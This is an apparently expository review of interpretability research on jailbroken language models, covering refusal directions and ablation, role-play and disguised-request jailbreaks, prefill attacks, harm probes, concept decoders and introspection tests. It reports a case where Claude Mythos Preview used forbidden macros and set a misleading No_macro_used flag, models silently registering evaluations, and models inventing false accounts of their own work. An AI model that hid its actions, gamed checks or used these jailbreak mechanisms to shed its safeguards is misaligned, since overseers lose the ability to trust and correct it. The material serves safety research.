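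They tested this better probe by replaying a conversation in which a chatbot comes to assert that it is conscious. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but flipped for questions about the model's own consciousness. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general questions, but from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions. After another conversation, in which the chatbot came to describe itself as a god, Gemma's accuracy on plain questions about its identity, such as whether it is a large language model, fell from 90.0% to 63.3%.

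Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play rather than a change of belief. Shanahan, who proposed the role-play account, is a co-author, but the experiments give independent reasons for it. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Scripts written by a different model had about as much effect as a conversation the model had produced itself. A story about a conscious language model had much less effect, even though it contained similar ideas, presumably because it did not cast the model as the speaker.

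The results probably differ from Sturgeon and colleagues' because the claims were about different things. Darwin's errors concern light, heredity and rocks, and general facts were stable in both studies. The claims that flipped were those the conversation had dwelt on, often about the speaker. The studies also used different models, and Lampinen's scripts made the model repeat claims about consciousness over several turns, whereas a system prompt that describes Darwin doesn't make it repeat his errors. Nobody has yet run both kinds of conversation on one model to separate these explanations.

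When a jailbroken model says its restrictions are lifted, it is making a claim about the speaker, and it may repeat that claim turn after turn, so historical beliefs are only a stand-in for it. Sturgeon and colleagues tested no persona that declared its rules gone. Their wider set of 30 personas did include HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the test statements for fictional characters were things that are true in the story's world. If Lampinen's result carries over, a truth probe could score "my restrictions are gone" as true merely because it fits the role, and a high score would then be no better evidence than the statement itself.

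Playing Darwin is also a poor stand-in for a jailbreak because it cannot make the aether exist, whereas playing an unrestricted character can make "I will answer that" true. Playing that character still does not make "someone has deleted my rules" true. To see whether a model represents this difference, researchers would have to probe the two claims separately in the same jailbroken conversation and compare the result for the first with whether the model then answers.

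## What measurements inside jailbroken models show

Refusals are easier to study with internal measurements than a model's beliefs about itself, because researchers can compare each measurement with whether the model refused or answered. They can therefore check whether a jailbreak removes something from the model, as the model implies when it says its restrictions are lifted, or only stops it from taking effect.

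### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and one token, and average each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless).

To measure how strongly a new set of activations *h* points in the direction of *r*, researchers divide *r* by its length to get *r̂*, then multiply the matching entries of *h* and *r̂* and add up the products. This sum is the projection *h*·*r̂*.

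Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average is (5, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (4, 3), its length is 5, and *r̂* is (0.8, 0.6). The projection of the harmful average is 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4, and that of the harmless average is 1.4. If a jailbreak prompt produces the activations (1, 2), the projection is 2.0, which is close to the harmless average, so the model will probably answer. But the very different activations (4, −2) also have a projection of 2.0. A projection leaves out everything at right angles to *r̂*, so a low value doesn't show that the model has lost any other information about the request.

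In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on separate requests. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the chosen direction made the models mostly stop refusing and write unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

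In one of those refusals, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The pattern that the researchers had added caused the refusal. Whether the stated reason was a confabulation depends on what that pattern represents. If it only makes refusal words more likely, the model made up the danger to fit a refusal already under way. If it also marks a request as harmful, the model may have correctly described its altered state while being wrong about yoga.

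Suppressing the direction did not always remove a model's other restraints. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from the weights of Llama 2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% under its default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, complied at similar rates with the prompt (79.2%) and without it (74.8%). Arditi and colleagues suspect that the two model families also respond differently to system prompts in general. If the altered Llama had said under its default prompt that nothing restricted it any more, it would have been mostly wrong.

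### Several directions with one main effect

Later work found that refusal is less simple than one direction suggests. According to Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that several independent directions can control it. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of professional advice, of tasks the model has no means of doing and of questions too vague to answer. They compared each pair of directions by cosine similarity,

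cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs in Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, and several were nearly perpendicular.

Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect in the three models tested. Stronger additions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made a model stress that it was not human, while another produced short expressions of confusion. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found a small core of features common to all the kinds of refusal, along with many features specific to one or a few.

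Suppression gave less uniform results. In Gemma, directions taken from a single kind of refusal each turned at most 14.1% of refusals into non-refusals, but a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. One direction can therefore suppress most refusals, as Arditi and colleagues found, if it is computed from varied enough examples. Joad and colleagues also report that suppressing a direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of that kind, which is hard to reconcile with the 14.1% maximum. After this suppression, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. If a model altered in this way said it would now answer anything, that statement would be false, even if the model did answer harmful requests.

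### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmfulness and refusal in a chat model's activations at two points in the prompt. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last of the few tokens that the software adds after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. They then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

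When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. So the activations first group requests by whether they are harmful, and then by whether the model will refuse them. The directions for harmfulness and refusal are also nearly perpendicular. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them.

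Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

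This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgment, since the refusal direction makes words like "No" more likely. In the comments under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, one of the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by producing refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

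If so, Gemma probably confabulated the danger of yoga. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found a representation of refusal rather than harm. Once Gemma had written that it was unable to help, a warning about danger was a likely continuation. Suppressing the refusal direction might likewise make "I can" more likely and so lead the model to say it is free, much as Lindsey's injected pattern could produce the word "love".

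Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong for some types of attack. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' probe results on fine-tuned models. When Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal in Qwen2 as a detector, it detected 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, detected 17.8%.

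### What role play weakens

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how much of each signal remains during a jailbreak. For every harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of answer. They gave both to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first plainly and then inside four role-play framings. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% when the requests were plain, and the framings cut them to between 0% and 10.4%.

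They first subtracted the average activations for the harmless partners from those for the harmful requests. Calling this contrast *r* for plain requests and *δ* for requests inside a role play, they computed

*ρ* = *δ*·*r* / ‖*r*‖².

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as before, and 0 means none of it is left along that direction. For example, if *r* has length 5 and *δ* extends 0.5 along it, *ρ* is 0.5 × 5 / 25 = 0.1.

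In three models, enough refusals survived role play to compare them with those it had overcome. When role play had overcome a refusal, the score in these models' later layers was 0.75–0.80 at the request but 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. When a refusal had survived, the score at those tokens was 0.26–0.30. The score was lower where role play had succeeded, as expected, but most of the fall from 1 happened in both groups. A model can still refuse when the signal is down to a third of its usual strength, so a weak reading does not by itself show that a jailbreak has worked.

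In three of the four models, the plain requests came with a short system prompt and the role-play requests did not, which may have affected the scores. Gemma 2 9B had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the weakened signal mattered. Restoring the missing contrast at the start of the reply brought back up to 100% of the lost refusals, and removing it from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Both figures are optimistic because they come from the best settings, tested on the same requests the researchers had used to build the changes. In later tests on new requests, undoing the effect of one part of the role play also brought refusals back, but not selectively. In Gemma, counteracting the fictional scenario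 raised refusals of the paired harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points.

The study also separated the role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. Averaged over all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. So a model that said it complied because of the character it was playing would be naming a real but usually minor cause.

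### Attacks that disguise the harm

Role-play jailbreaks usually state the harmful request openly. Other attacks disguise it, and these can weaken the harm signal as well. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that several types of jailbreak made activations at the end of the prompt much less similar to a harmfulness direction. The researchers validated that direction by showing that adding it made a model refuse harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues' later results show that this check is not enough, because adding a refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless questions.

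In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harm and refusal separately for three types of attack. They took readings from the prompt and from the first 32 tokens of the reply. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
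| Rewording of the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Reworded requests succeeded as jailbreaks even though the refusal signal was active, which is puzzling because an active signal should lead the model to refuse. The pattern was also less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B, where persona framing and rewording both left moderate to high readings for harm and refusal. The strength of the refusal signal in the prompt evidently doesn't determine what a model will do.

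Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. But the harmful text alone could account for the readings behind this conclusion. They derived the direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and they plotted each attack at the token with the highest reading. By that token, the model is processing harmful text that it has just written.

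A more informative experiment used HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), which fine-tunes a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals become active together on harmful material. HARC cut the average success rate of four types of attack from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Against code disguises, where the harm signal was weakest, the rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. One would expect this pattern if HARC connects an existing harm signal to refusal. But HARC also trains the model on ordinary examples of refusals, and that training alone, on the same data, lowered the averages to 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, so the coupling can explain only part of the improvement.

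Models can fail to recognize harmful requests even when the requests aren't disguised. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English but 82.9% of the same requests in Yoruba. Suppressing a refusal direction taken from English also removed refusals in the other languages they tested, so the languages seem to share a mechanism for refusing. The researchers attribute the weakness to the earlier step of recognizing harm, because the models' activations often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English.

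### What "my rules are gone" gets wrong

"My rules are gone" misdescribes these internal states in a different way for each type of attack. After a successful role-play jailbreak, the activations still distinguish the harmful request from a harmless one. The model can also still turn such a difference into a refusal, since restoring the signal at the start of the reply brings refusals back. The model would be more accurate if it said that the harm signal is having less effect than usual in this conversation.

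When an attack disguises the request, the model may comply because its activations don't represent the request as harmful. In that case the rule is still in place, but the model has failed to apply it, like a customs officer who passes a mislabelled parcel. If such a model says it is unrestricted, that statement most likely comes from something else in the prompt.

A jailbroken model's statement that its rules have changed comes closest to being true after refusal ablation, because ablation suppresses the refusal direction in every conversation. But Kabir and Tiganj's ablated Llama still judged harmful requests much as the original did, and other kinds of refusal can remain after ablation.

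### What a probe may be reading

These conclusions depend on whether a direction that researchers call harmfulness tracks harm. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious problem with a related kind of instrument, detectors that check whether a text complies with a written regulation. In one example, a data-protection rule requires personal data to be deleted within 90 days, and someone has kept it for 400. A detector in practical use flagged this violation, but it also flagged the same case when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one and when they removed the rule entirely.

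All the guard models and activation probes that Sadhu and colleagues tested had this fault. Some of the guard models never receive the rule, so they could not have used it. One that did receive it cited the right clause 91–95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for one that permitted the conduct.

Sadhu and colleagues' own probe was a difference of averages, like the refusal direction. They tested it on 11 datasets, leaving each one out of the calibration in turn. On average, the probe ranked an acceptable text above a violating one 72.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based only on the words in the text had the same average, but the two did well on different datasets. On a large set of regulatory cases, the probe scored 78.3% and the word classifier 52.3%, while on legal questions the probe scored 54.9% and the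 word classifier 86.5%. Most of these experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, and obeying a regulation is different from refusing a request.

Harm probes could have a similar fault, since much of what they detect is differences in subject and wording. The harm signal that persists under role play might then show only that the harmful words are still in the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing requests on the same topic, but the harmful and harmless versions still had to differ in some words. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm is a better safeguard because adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer, which shows that the direction influences the model's judgment as well as being detectable by a probe.

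Neither study shows that the signal is related to rules. An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same request about an unusual but harmless topic under two system prompts, one that permits the topic and one that forbids it. If the signal were the same under both, it would not indicate which rules were in force, so nobody could use it to check a model's claim that its rules had changed.

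### Putting questions to the activations

A probe can answer only the question that someone trained it for. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a more flexible instrument, which takes a model's activations and a question in plain English and writes an answer. It has two parts. The encoder reduces the activations *a* at each token to a short list of concepts:

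*a*′ = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*a* + *b*).

Here *W*₁ and *b* score the activations against 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and *W*₂ turns the result back into activations. The decoder, a copy of the model under study with a trained adapter, receives *a*′ and the question but not the original activations. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to extract concepts that are useful for many questions.

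Huang and colleagues first trained both parts on web pages. The decoder had to use the activations on one stretch of text to predict the words that came next. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about the model's assumptions about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. None of this training was about jailbreaks.

The jailbreak test used Llama 3.1 8B, 50 harmful actions and three types of attack. Huang and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced dangerous instructions. They gave the decoder the activations from the prompt, without the reply, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. For comparison, they asked Llama itself similar questions, either as the next turn of the conversation or about a transcript, with the reply visible or hidden. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer showed awareness of the harmful act.

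When the attack set the request inside a dream, the decoder's answers showed this awareness in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method. The results for the other attacks varied more. On the most complicated attack, removing the decoder's limit of 16 concepts more than tripled its score.

The 50% hit rate has several weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested three wordings of the question and reported the best one for each method and attack, which raises all the scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. The results come from one small model and depend on another model's judgment. All the test prompts were successful jailbreaks, so the study didn't measure how often the decoder raises false alarms. If the decoder also reported a harmful act behind 5% of harmless requests in the same disguise, its reports would have a likelihood ratio of 10, but at 40% the ratio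 would be only 1.25.

Llama's low scores also have more than one possible cause. When the question comes as the next turn of a jailbroken conversation, the jailbreak may still be in effect, and a model that doesn't mention the harmful act may be continuing the fiction. Asking about a transcript should reduce this problem, but Huang and colleagues report that even then the model often couldn't recognise what it had done.

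### The secret hint and the clever trick

In another test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers by position, such as the 9,950th, having confirmed that it had not memorised the answers. When they added the right answer to the user's message as a "top-secret shortcut", the model answered correctly. But when they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to invent one, such as "a special trick I've learned to quickly compute prime numbers". The decoder revealed the hint much more often than the model did, using the activations on the user's message. It did best without the limit on concepts, and LatentQA, an earlier decoder without such a limit, came a close second.

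Llama may have invented the trick to keep up a pretence the user had asked for, which would make it role-play compliance rather than the confabulation it looks like. The user had described the hint as secret, and one of the decoder's sample answers mentions a recommendation to pretend that the assistant had found the number itself. The decoder also had an easier task, because the hint was in the text that produced the activations it received. It could mention the hint without detecting that Llama had used it. The best evidence that Llama used the hint is that it gave a prime number it could not otherwise have known.

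Huang and colleagues also compared the decoder's answers with the reasons Llama gives for refusing harmful requests. Llama usually cites the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half its answers mentioned legal liability. In support, they note that a law-related concept was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it may be active for other reasons. The question also hinted at a selfish motive.

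The decoder's explanation of an arithmetic mistake has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder linked this mistake to dates in about 30% of its answers. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. Researchers could test the liability explanation in the same way by suppressing the legal concept and checking whether Llama still refused.

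### Internal readings of Claude

Anthropic has applied similar tools to much larger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, has a chapter on the model's internals. The chapter covers attempts to hide wrongdoing and cases where the model internally represents that it is being tested but does not say so.

*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, recounts a case from the card in which the model used macros in a task where it was not supposed to, then set a variable called No_macro_used to True. The rest of the program never used the variable. Anthropic's tool for putting activations into words produced the description "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's written reasoning did not mention any such trick.

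The variable's name was a false statement by the model about what it had done, and anyone could have found that out by reading the code. The tool added a motive, which may be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, explains that the tool was an earlier version of the same model, trained to summarise the activations at single tokens, and that it may confabulate. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it appears consistently in the tool's summaries across tokens. As with recited system prompts, consistent summaries could still share a bias, such as a tendency to describe any odd piece of code as a deception.

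In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presented a method of this kind with a check built into its training. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one module turns activations into a description, and a second module reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Training rewards reconstructions that closely match the original activations. A description that omits something important should score badly, but a false detail might not lower the score if the second module learns to ignore it.

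In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach reports that the method registered "this is an evaluation" on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude's own statements gave no sign of this difference. The reading was more than 26 times as likely on the benchmark as in real conversations, a far higher ratio than for any self-description by Kabir and Tiganj's altered models. It may still reflect the format of benchmark problems, which look quite unlike most conversations, rather than the model concluding that somebody is testing it.

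Neither example involves a jailbreak, but researchers could use the same method when a jailbroken model announces that its restrictions have been lifted. They would read the model's activations at the words of the announcement, then read an unaltered model's activations as it writes the same words as dialogue in a story. If the descriptions of the two sets of activations matched, the jailbroken model would probably be playing a part too.

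## Whether a model can tell that its internal state was altered

Probes and decoders read a model's activations from outside. A jailbroken model would have to use information about its own activations to report accurately that something inside it has changed. Researchers can test for this ability by making a known change to the activations and asking the model about it. The usual method is concept injection, which adds a chosen concept's activation pattern to the model's activations without changing the text. Lindsey, at Anthropic, tried it on nine Claude models.

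To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply. Subtracting the average for the same request about other words leaves what is specific to bread:

*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words).

In a separate conversation, a message explains that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model's mind and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey changed the activations at the chosen layer to

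*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, the model received the same text and no injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The models that Anthropic released raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still get through 100 trials without one about 5% of the time, so 3% is a cautious upper limit. Even at that rate, the likelihood ratio would be 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7, and a correct report would raise the probability of an injection from 10% to about 43%. A denial would lower it only to about 8%, because the models missed most injections.

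In line with Lindsey's four conditions for introspection, a reply counted only if it named the injected concept and claimed to notice something before mentioning that concept. This meant the model could not have worked out the answer from its own words. There is only indirect evidence that the model detected the injection before describing it. Injecting a pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it should make "yes" more likely. When Lindsey injected the same patterns and asked unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" any more often.

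In some failed trials, the injected concept affected the model's words without the model noticing it. With "ocean" injected, a model denied detecting any thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even in successful trials, the model added details that the experiment could not check, such as that the thought felt unnaturally intense. Lindsey suspects these details were confabulated.

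Users don't normally explain concept injection before questioning a chatbot. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered yes in 42% of 50 injection trials and 20% of control trials. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.1, which would raise a 10% prior probability of injection to about 19%. Only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

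### A word the model did not choose

Some systems let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, and attackers often use this to jailbreak the model. Lindsey used a harmless version to test whether a model can tell its own words from someone else's. He asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, Claude usually called the word an accident.

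Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. The matching concept had a stronger effect than a random one, and injecting it after the forced word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, as if it had compared the word with what it had been about to say.

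In both versions, someone other than the model chose the word. The model's answer was based on its internal state each time, but the injection made the answer wrong, so a model's account of what happened can be false even when it draws on the model's earlier activations.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked jailbroken models Lindsey's follow-up question. They forced the opening of replies to 1,085 harmful requests in ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, let the models finish, and asked the models whether they had intended the replies. Where the attack had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed that they had intended the forced replies 25.3% of the time on average.

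Qwen3 14B was best at distinguishing forced replies from ordinary ones. It disowned 87.3% of its forced replies and 13.2% of its ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6.6. But the forced replies were harmful and the ordinary ones were mostly refusals, so a person could have told them apart by reading. When Nguyen and colleagues forced a harmless opening instead, the Qwen models claimed the resulting replies as their own about as often as they claimed unforced ones. Gemma models disowned these replies more often than unforced ones, but the harmless openings were unrelated to the request, which any reader could notice.

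The models' reasons for disowning a reply varied by family. Llama models mostly cited their policies and Qwen models a lack of intent, while Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety protocols in 53.1% of cases. Gemma's explanation resembles a claim that the filters are off. It is roughly right about the result, since the model had produced something it would normally refuse, but it doesn't mention that a person wrote the reply's opening words.

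The wording of the question mattered a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not someone had. Training models to answer the question about intention correctly did not improve their answers about tampering. The training also made most of them easier to jailbreak by the same method.

Models are no better at reporting tampering that happens in the middle of an answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed the output of 19 models while the models were writing it. Every model gave the following text a lower probability. Almost none of them reported tampering, and those that mentioned the oddity gave an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The drop in probability shows only that the altered text was unexpected,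 not that the models recognised that someone else wrote it.

### What removing refusal does to the answers

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues removed refusals from Google's Gemma 3 27B before asking it about an injection, which none of the experiments above did. They compared the ordinary chat model, a copy with its refusal direction suppressed, and the base model. The table gives the share of trials in which each version claimed to detect an injected thought.

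| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims with an injection | Claims without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an injection after a claim, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | 0.93–0.99 | 9–10% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% | No finite estimate | No finite estimate |
| Refusal-ablated chat model | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 49% |

The base model claimed to detect a thought about equally often with and without an injection, so its claims are not evidence that it detected injections. Judged on the injection trials alone, it might have seemed four times as perceptive as the chat model.

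Refusal ablation increased correct detections about sixfold but also introduced false alarms. The ablated model detected 63.8% of injections and had a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, so its report of an injection multiplies the odds of one by 8.7. This raises a prior probability of 10% to nearly 50%. The chat model reported injections less often, but each report was probably stronger evidence. Its reports multiply the odds by more than 8.7 if its true false-alarm rate is below about 1.2%. A denial is stronger evidence when it comes from the ablated model, where it lowers the probability of an injection from 10% to about 4%, compared with 9% for the chat model.

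Macar and colleagues suspected that when chat models learn to refuse, they also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which keeps them from reporting what they otherwise could. To test this without ablation, they trained five models to prefer replies that affirm such states over replies that deny them. The models generally got better at detecting changes to their internal states, while false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to write in an emotional style produced many more false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to come from weakening the denial, not just from more emotional language.

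Anthropic trained its "helpful-only" models to avoid refusals. In Lindsey's experiments, some of these models often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 made this claim considerably more often with an injection than without one.

Removing refusal therefore changes how readily a model talks about its internals. This makes its statements a poor way to compare a jailbroken model with the original, because the jailbreak changes both the model's internals and how it reports on them. Suppose a user who cannot inject anything asks both versions of Gemma whether they detect an injected thought. A claim to have detected one would be false, but it would be evidence that the claim came from the ablated version, which makes such claims 7.3% of the time.

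Nobody asked the ablated model about the ablation itself. The question was about an injected concept, and the model's refusal direction was suppressed whether or not a concept was injected. Ablation may also be harder to notice than an injected concept, because it removes a pattern that is strong mainly when a request is harmful, so there may be little difference to detect during a neutral question. Kabir and Tiganj did ask ablated models about their behaviour and training, and the answers hardly distinguished those models from the originals.

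Refusal ablation had the opposite effect on the question about forced replies. When Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in six models, the rates at which each model claimed ordinary and forced replies came within 6 percentage points of each other. In four of the models, this was mainly because they claimed more of the forced replies. Suppressing random directions also narrowed the difference in several models, though generally by less. A model without refusals is more likely to write a harmful reply without being forced, so its claim that it meant a forced one may be partly right.

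These results fit together if refusal training both discourages models from claiming to have thoughts and leads them to disown harmful text. An ablated model would then be more likely to report a strange thought and less likely to say that something had gone wrong with a harmful answer.

How the question is framed also affects false alarms. The chat version of Gemma raised no false alarms when Macar and colleagues swapped the speakers' roles or removed the role labels, although it detected fewer injections. But it reported injected thoughts that weren't there when they recast the conversation as a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. Many jailbreaks set up this kind of fiction. The prompt also gives each trial a number, and the zero false-alarm rate holds for trials 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30"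 reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

### Something odd or something injected

A model that correctly answers "yes" may have detected the injection itself or only that something was unusual, because nothing unusual happens in the other trials in Lindsey's design. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not directly alter its activations.

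Singh and colleagues first let the models give only two answers, that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, as Claude had, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that a thought had been injected, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-answer test but failed the three-answer one.

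A jailbreak prompt is also unusual, so if a model can't tell a strange instruction from a change to its activations, an attack that works only through the conversation could lead it to report that someone has altered it. Singh and colleagues argue that a model can succeed in Lindsey's test through a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't conclude that the models are incapable of introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell unusual prompts from altered activations.

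Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that large open models could detect that something was wrong when they could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came sooner than correct ones. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the ablated Gemma named the right concept in 24.1% of injection trials, less than two fifths of the number in which it detected something.

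*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models, injection made "yes" more likely as an answer to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. This shift explained all of the models' apparent ability to detect injections. Lindsey's check with unrelated questions found no such shift in Opus 4.1, so the explanation does not apply to every model.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for concept-specific information in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed a prewritten first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model whether one had occurred, so it had to rely on what remained in its stored activations. By default, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining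 how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The likelihood ratio therefore rose from 1.5 to about 50, at which a "yes" would raise the probability of an injection from 10% to about 85%.

The model could often identify the concept as well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a list of nine and measured the mutual information between the injected concept *x* and the model's choice *y*:

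*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice is 0 bits if the choice reveals nothing about the concept and 3.17 bits if it always identifies the concept. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time when those were the injected concepts, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The model could not produce this pattern merely by detecting that something was odd. However, these figures come from a late layer, not from the model's actual answers. The signals for both detection and identification weakened in the last few layers, so a model can deny that its state was altered even when its earlier layers contain information about the change.

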